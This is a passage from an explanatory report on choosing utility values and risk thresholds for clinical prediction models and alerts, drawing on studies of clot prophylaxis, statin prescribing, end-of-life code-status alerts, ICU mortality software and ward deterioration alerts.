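| Doctors' prescribing | 1.25% | 26% |
| Clot rate at the cutoff of an existing points score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' survey answers | 5.4% | Under 4% |

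Trials are the best source for a treatment's effects. In trials, heparin multiplied the risk of a clot by 0.54 and the risk of major bleeding by 1.65. But trials do not measure how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. Mittman and colleagues gave clots and bleeds equal weight when they added them up to compare the thresholds, which is itself a choice of utility values.

Costs account for the gap between 0.3% and 1.0%. At 0.3%, heparin does a patient slightly more good than harm, while at 1.0% the gain is large enough to justify spending $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality. An evaluator who uses the lower figure assumes the money and nursing time have no better use.

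Stated preferences were the least consistent source. The survey asked doctors what risk they considered high, and how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found no correlation between individual doctors' answers to the two questions (r = −0.05), although the typical answers, 5% and 50 patients, seem to agree. The risk threshold implied by the second answer also depends on the assumed treatment effect. If heparin prevents 46% of clots, as in the 2026 paper, treating 50 patients to prevent one clot implies a threshold of 1 / (50 × 0.46) = 4.3%. The published threshold of 5.4% matches the 37% effect used in 2024.

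Both figures are several times the threshold at which the doctors prescribed. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites earlier evidence of the same mismatch, so an evaluator who asks clinicians for a threshold should also look at their treatment decisions.

Prescribing is hard to reduce to one number, though. The 1.25% threshold is the risk at which a fitted curve gives a patient a 50% chance of receiving heparin. Yet 61% of all patients received it, and only 26% were at or above that risk. Even if doctors treated every patient in that 26%, they must also have treated about 47% of the patients below the threshold.

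The 0.9% threshold is close to the result of the full decision analysis only by coincidence. For a model with accurate risks, the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity falls near the event rate, here about 1.0%, whether the event is a rash or a death. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes the general point that nobody can calculate the best threshold from predictors and outcomes alone.

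### Learning a threshold from past decisions

Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, set out a method for using observed practice. They calculated the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke for 4,705 patients who had cholesterol tests at Stanford before 2013, and recorded whether a doctor prescribed a statin within 180 days. They then fitted the curve

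P(treatment) = logistic(b₁ × log(risk) + b₂)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability, and b₁ and b₂ come from the data. A hospital can read off the risk for any chance of treatment and compare it with a proposed cutoff, also called an operating point.

The chance of treatment was 50% at a risk of 23.0%, where doctors as a group seemed indifferent between treating and not treating. It was 22.2%, the share of all patients who received a statin, at a risk of 3.6%. The odds at these two risk thresholds imply weights of 0.30 and 0.04 on a false positive, an eightfold difference from the same records. Patel and colleagues say that only the 50% point is meaningful in decision theory, and offer the other as a reference.

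Prescribing also changed gradually around the 50% point. The two thresholds imply that doubling a patient's risk raised the odds of a prescription by only about 60%. Doctors may have disagreed with each other, or considered things that the risk score omits, such as a patient's dislike of tablets.

The method works even if no doctor has used the model, and a hospital can repeat it later to see whether practice has shifted. Its main weakness is that past practice may be wrong. Patel and colleagues warn that using a learned threshold could build outdated knowledge, or bias against a group of patients, into the software.

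### The Sherbrooke end-of-life study

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) judged four models using a utility value taken from practice. The models predict death within a year for patients admitted to two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec. An alert would prompt the doctor to discuss the patient's goals and record a code status order, which states whether the patient wants resuscitation or a breathing tube.

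The test data covered 22,034 hospital stays. Doctors recorded orders in 7,648 of them, and in 2,599 of those the patient died within a year. The orders therefore had a precision of 34%. Taseen and Ethier treated an order for a patient who died within the year as a true positive, and any other order as a false positive that cost clinicians' time. They then chose the weight on a false positive that gives usual care a net benefit of zero:

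weight = 2,599 / 5,049 = 0.51

On this view, doctors acted as though an unnecessary discussion cost about half as much as a needed one was worth.

In the simulation, each model sent alerts for the 10% of stays with the highest risk. Every alert led to an order, and patients without an alert received usual care. The numbers of added orders below follow from the published results.

| Model | AUROC | Alerts per added true positive | Added true positives | Added false positives | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
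|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 predictors | 0.85 | 5.4 | 404 | 361 | 9.9 |
| 12 predictors | 0.80 | 8.4 | 261 | 421 | 2.0 |
| 9 predictors | 0.79 | 10.7 | 206 | 447 | −1.1 |
| 4 predictors | 0.77 | 10.9 | 204 | 503 | −2.5 |

Only two models beat usual care. The models with 12 and 9 predictors have almost the same AUROC, but one has positive utility and the other has negative utility.

This result is sensitive to the weight on false positives. The weakest model adds 204 true positives and 503 false ones, so it matches usual care at a weight of about 0.40. At lower weights, all four models beat usual care. The spending figures in the Stanford simulation of advance care planning imply a weight of 0.39 for a similar conversation, which would be just low enough for all four to do so.

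The weight of 0.51 may also be too high, because it assumes that the average order had no net value. If doctors record an order for every patient above a certain risk threshold, an order has no net value only for a patient exactly at that threshold. Everyone else with an order has a higher risk, so the precision of all the orders, 34%, must be above the threshold. If the threshold was 28%, the weight would be 0.39.

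The method can also reward poor practice. If doctors had recorded the same number of orders for patients picked at random, precision would have been about 17% and the weight 0.21. False positives would then have carried a small penalty because doctors had chosen patients carelessly.

### Whether current practice should set the standard

Observed practice reflects real limits on time, covers thousands of decisions and needs no survey. But Taseen and Ethier wanted alerts because practice fell short. In 31% of stays by patients who died within a year, nobody recorded an order. These patients were younger on average than those with an order (68 compared with 77) and far more likely to be on a surgical service. Doctors may simply have thought of the discussion less often for surgical patients, so it would be odd to conclude that they valued it less.

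Taseen and Ethier also suggest that doctors may overestimate how long these discussions take. If so, the weight reflects a mistaken belief as well as a preference. An evaluator can use the observed weight as one end of a range and get the other end from patients or from the measured length of the discussions.

The Sherbrooke calculation also subtracts nothing for the alerts themselves. With the best model, about 1,440 of the 2,204 alerts concerned patients who received an order anyway. If the calculation subtracted 0.05 true positives per alert, as on the ward, the best model's net benefit would fall from 9.9 to 4.9 per 1,000 stays, and the 12-predictor model's from 2.0 to −3.0. The hospital could avoid part of this loss by withholding alerts when the record already contained an order.

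### Testing whether a missing row matters

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, left out a larger part of the table. They estimated whether software that predicts death within six hours in intensive care would be worth its price in South Korea. They assumed that the software had a sensitivity of 55.1% and that staff's response to a correct alert would cut the risk of death by 15%. They had no trial of the software, so they based the 15% reduction on studies of specialist staffing and remote monitoring.

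At the developer-supplied price of about $890 per monitored admission, the software cost about $6,200 per QALY, below the study's limit of $29,600. But the study assigned no separate cost to false positives. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate costs where false alerts create a lot of work. It also means that software alerting for every patient would have scored better than the real product, because its sensitivity would be 100% and its price the same.

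An evaluator can test a missing row without knowing its true value, by working out how large it would have to be to change the decision:

break-even cost per false alert = margin per admission / false alerts per admission

Lee and colleagues found that the software would remain worthwhile up to a price of about $4,840 per admission, which leaves a margin of $3,950. They also tested a smaller, 5% reduction in deaths. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, the software is worth about $1,610 and the margin falls to $720. The costs per false alert in the table are invented.

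| Reduction in deaths after a correct alert | Margin per admission | False alerts that use it up at $20 each | False alerts that use it up at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $3,950 | 198 | 40 |
| 5% | $720 | 36 | 7 |

With a 15% reduction, the missing row would probably not change the conclusion. With a 5% reduction, seven false alerts could change it if each led to $100 of tests and staff time. The hospital therefore needs to count false alerts per admission, which it can do before showing the software to staff.

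Alert fatigue can also reduce the benefit. The software still covers its price if staff respond to more than 18% of correct alerts in the 15% case, or more than 55% in the 5% case.

Counting this fatigue twice could change the conclusion. Suppose that fatigue reduces the response to 80% in the 5% case. The benefit falls by about $320, to $1,290, and the margin falls to $400. Subtracting another $320 as a "fatigue cost" of the alerts would leave a margin of $80, and a small charge for staff time would then make the software wrongly appear to cost more than it is worth.

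### Why past data cannot settle the values

The benefit of acting on a true positive is the difference between a patient's outcome with the intervention, which Schuler and colleagues write as Y(1), and the outcome without it, Y(0). This is the hardest value to check because past records come from patients for whom nobody acted on the model, so they contain only Y(0).

Even if the intervention works equally well for everyone, true positives are a fair guide to prevented events only if past care did not include the intervention and future patients resemble past ones. When the model makes repeated predictions for the same patient, we must also assume that an alert doesn't change later measurements, which is implausible because the alert is meant to change the patient's condition.

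Schuler and colleagues used a simulation to show what can go wrong. Each patient is a point moving along a line under random forces, and an event occurs if the point crosses a mark. The intervention pushes the point away from the mark, but fails if the point is already moving too fast. They compared the number of true positives in data without interventions to the number of events prevented in a simulated trial, allowing one alert per patient.

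| Cutoff | True positives in past data | Events prevented in the trial | Prevented events per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 702 | 606 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 348 | 74 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 27 | 2.1 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the true positives but removes 88% of the benefit, probably because the alerts come when the point is already moving too fast. The last row must partly reflect chance, because 24 alerts cannot have prevented 27 events. An evaluator who raises the ward model's cutoff but keeps the benefit of a true positive at 1 assumes that later alerts work as well as earlier ones.

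Data collected after a model goes live have the opposite problem, because when an alert leads staff to prevent a deterioration, the records count that alert as a false positive. Suppose ward staff respond to half of the 30 true alerts and prevent half of those deteriorations. On average, the records then show 22.5 true positives and 127.5 false positives, so precision appears to drop from 20% to 15%. Putting these counts into the ward formula gives a total of −2.6 instead of 1.5, and the hospital might switch off alerts that are preventing deteriorations.

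Observed practice also changes. In the 2024 version of the clot study, most doctors had used a calculator that labelled patients high risk at 0.75%. These doctors gave heparin to 48% of patients, while those who did not use the calculator gave it to 76%. The groups were not randomised, but a threshold learned from the doctors who used the calculator would partly reproduce its cutoff.

### Checking the values on the ward

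Hospitals can check the values by running the model silently, introducing it in stages or randomising what staff see.

| Check | What it can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Number of first alerts, accuracy, and how often staff act before the model | Response, interruption cost and benefit |
| Staged rollout | Total effect of the model, training and channel, and changes in response over time | The separate effect of the channel |
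| Randomising visible and silent alerts | Effect of showing the alert | Whether another channel would do better |
| Randomising the channel | Differences in response and outcomes between channels | Gain over usual care, unless one group has no output |

Silent running is safe and takes few resources, and it can rule out a model that flags only patients whom staff are already treating. It should take place shortly before launch, because precision can fall between the silent run and live use, as it did at City of Hope.

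In a staged rollout, wards switch on the model on different dates, ideally in random order. Each month, the evaluator compares wards that have the model with those still waiting. This suits a hospital that plans to install the model everywhere anyway. The analysis has to allow for seasonal and other changes during the rollout, because more wards have the model at the end than at the start.

Schuler and colleagues favour randomised trials that activate the alert in one group, suppress it in the other, and count both outcomes and alerts. The kidney injury trial used this design. Randomising patients gives large groups, but the same nurse may then look after patients from both. If the nurse takes the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk, patients with suppressed alerts may get less care than usual, and the alert will look better than it is. The nurse also receives about half the usual number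 of alerts, so the trial may understate alert fatigue. Randomising whole wards avoids both problems but needs many wards.

Checking response rates takes far fewer patients than checking outcomes. Suppose staff respond to 50% of true positives sent as alerts and 20% of those shown on a display. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 39 true positives per channel, which means about 1,300 ward patients per channel. If a response prevents deterioration half the time, 4.25% of patients deteriorate with the alert and 4.7% with the display. Detecting that difference would take about 33,000 patients per channel. A single hospital can therefore measure its own response probabilities, but will usually have to rely on larger trials to estimate the benefit of a response.

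The harm from interrupting staff needs its own measurement, such as the time they take to return to a task or the number of errors in interrupted drug rounds, because it can't be inferred from the override rate or the number of deaths.

### Whose losses count

An alert takes the nurse's time and concentration, while the patient is the one who suffers if nobody notices a deterioration. Staff may therefore give too much weight to interruptions if they set the values alone, and patients may each reasonably want an alert even at a very low risk, since somebody else deals with it.

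In the Sherbrooke data, patients' preferences and doctors' behaviour imply very different weights on a false positive. Among patients with a code status order, most of those with a predicted risk above about 10% to 15% did not want resuscitation. Taseen and Ethier think patients would probably accept a discussion at that level of risk, but using it as the threshold would trigger alerts for more than half of all admissions. The odds at 10% to 15% give a weight of 0.11 to 0.18 on a false positive, compared with 0.51 from the doctors' behaviour.

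In *Applicability Area*, Liu, Wei and Lehmann take the perspective of a provider choosing for a whole population, but value the outcomes as patients would. Under this approach, an interruption matters mainly because of its effect on other patients. If a nurse answers a false alert and so gives another patient pain relief ten minutes late, the evaluator can measure the harm of that delay in the same unit as the harm of a missed deterioration. The approach leaves out staff stress and exhaustion, which matter in themselves and may eventually make staff leave.

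People will sometimes disagree on a value. For the ward's alert, an interruption cost of 0.01 gives a total of 7.5, a cost of 0.05 gives 1.5, and a cost of 0.1 gives −6. Averaging the values would hide that the decision depends on whose value the hospital accepts. The evaluator should report the total under each value and let the people responsible for the ward decide openly.

### Using the values in another hospital

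Utilities can change from one hospital to the next even when the model performs equally well. In Sherbrooke, the 244-predictor model had an AUROC of 0.85 at both hospitals, but each added true positive took 4.4 alerts at the first and 11.0 at the second. For the four-predictor model, the figures were 8.8 and 114. Doctors at the second hospital already recorded orders for 81% of patients who died within a year, compared with 62% at the first, so there was less to gain. The weight from observed practice also differed, at 0.43 for the first hospital and 0.60 for the second.

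Whether a model is worth using also depends on the event rate. Liu and colleagues calculate the range of event rates for which using a model is better than treating everybody or nobody. At its cutoff, the ward model predicts deterioration in 60% of patients who deteriorate and 12.6% of those who stay well. If an unnecessary work-up lowers utility by 0.1 and we leave alerts out of the calculation for now, the model is useful when between 2.1% and 18% of patients deteriorate. Below that range it is better to treat nobody, and above it to treat everybody.

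Liu and colleagues combine such ranges across all cutoffs into one score, the applicability area. In a diabetes data set, the model with the largest area ranked only 23rd by AUROC. However, a tiny gain adds as much to the score as a large one, and the score includes event rates that a given hospital will never see. A hospital considering a model will find the range at the cutoff it plans to use more useful.

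The response probability and the harm from interruptions narrow that range. With the ward's values of 0.5 and 0.05 for these, the alert does more good than harm only if at least 4.5% of patients deteriorate. On the ward, 5% do. In a hospital with the same model, staff behaviour and values but a deterioration rate of 4%, the total utility per 1,000 patients would be −1.3.

A hospital can borrow some values more safely than others. A drug may prevent a similar proportion of events elsewhere if the patients are similar. Prices, staffing, existing alerts and the speed of usual care are local, so the evaluator should measure them again. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their cost per QALY outside Korea, but suggest that other countries could use the framework with local costs, workflows and patient numbers.
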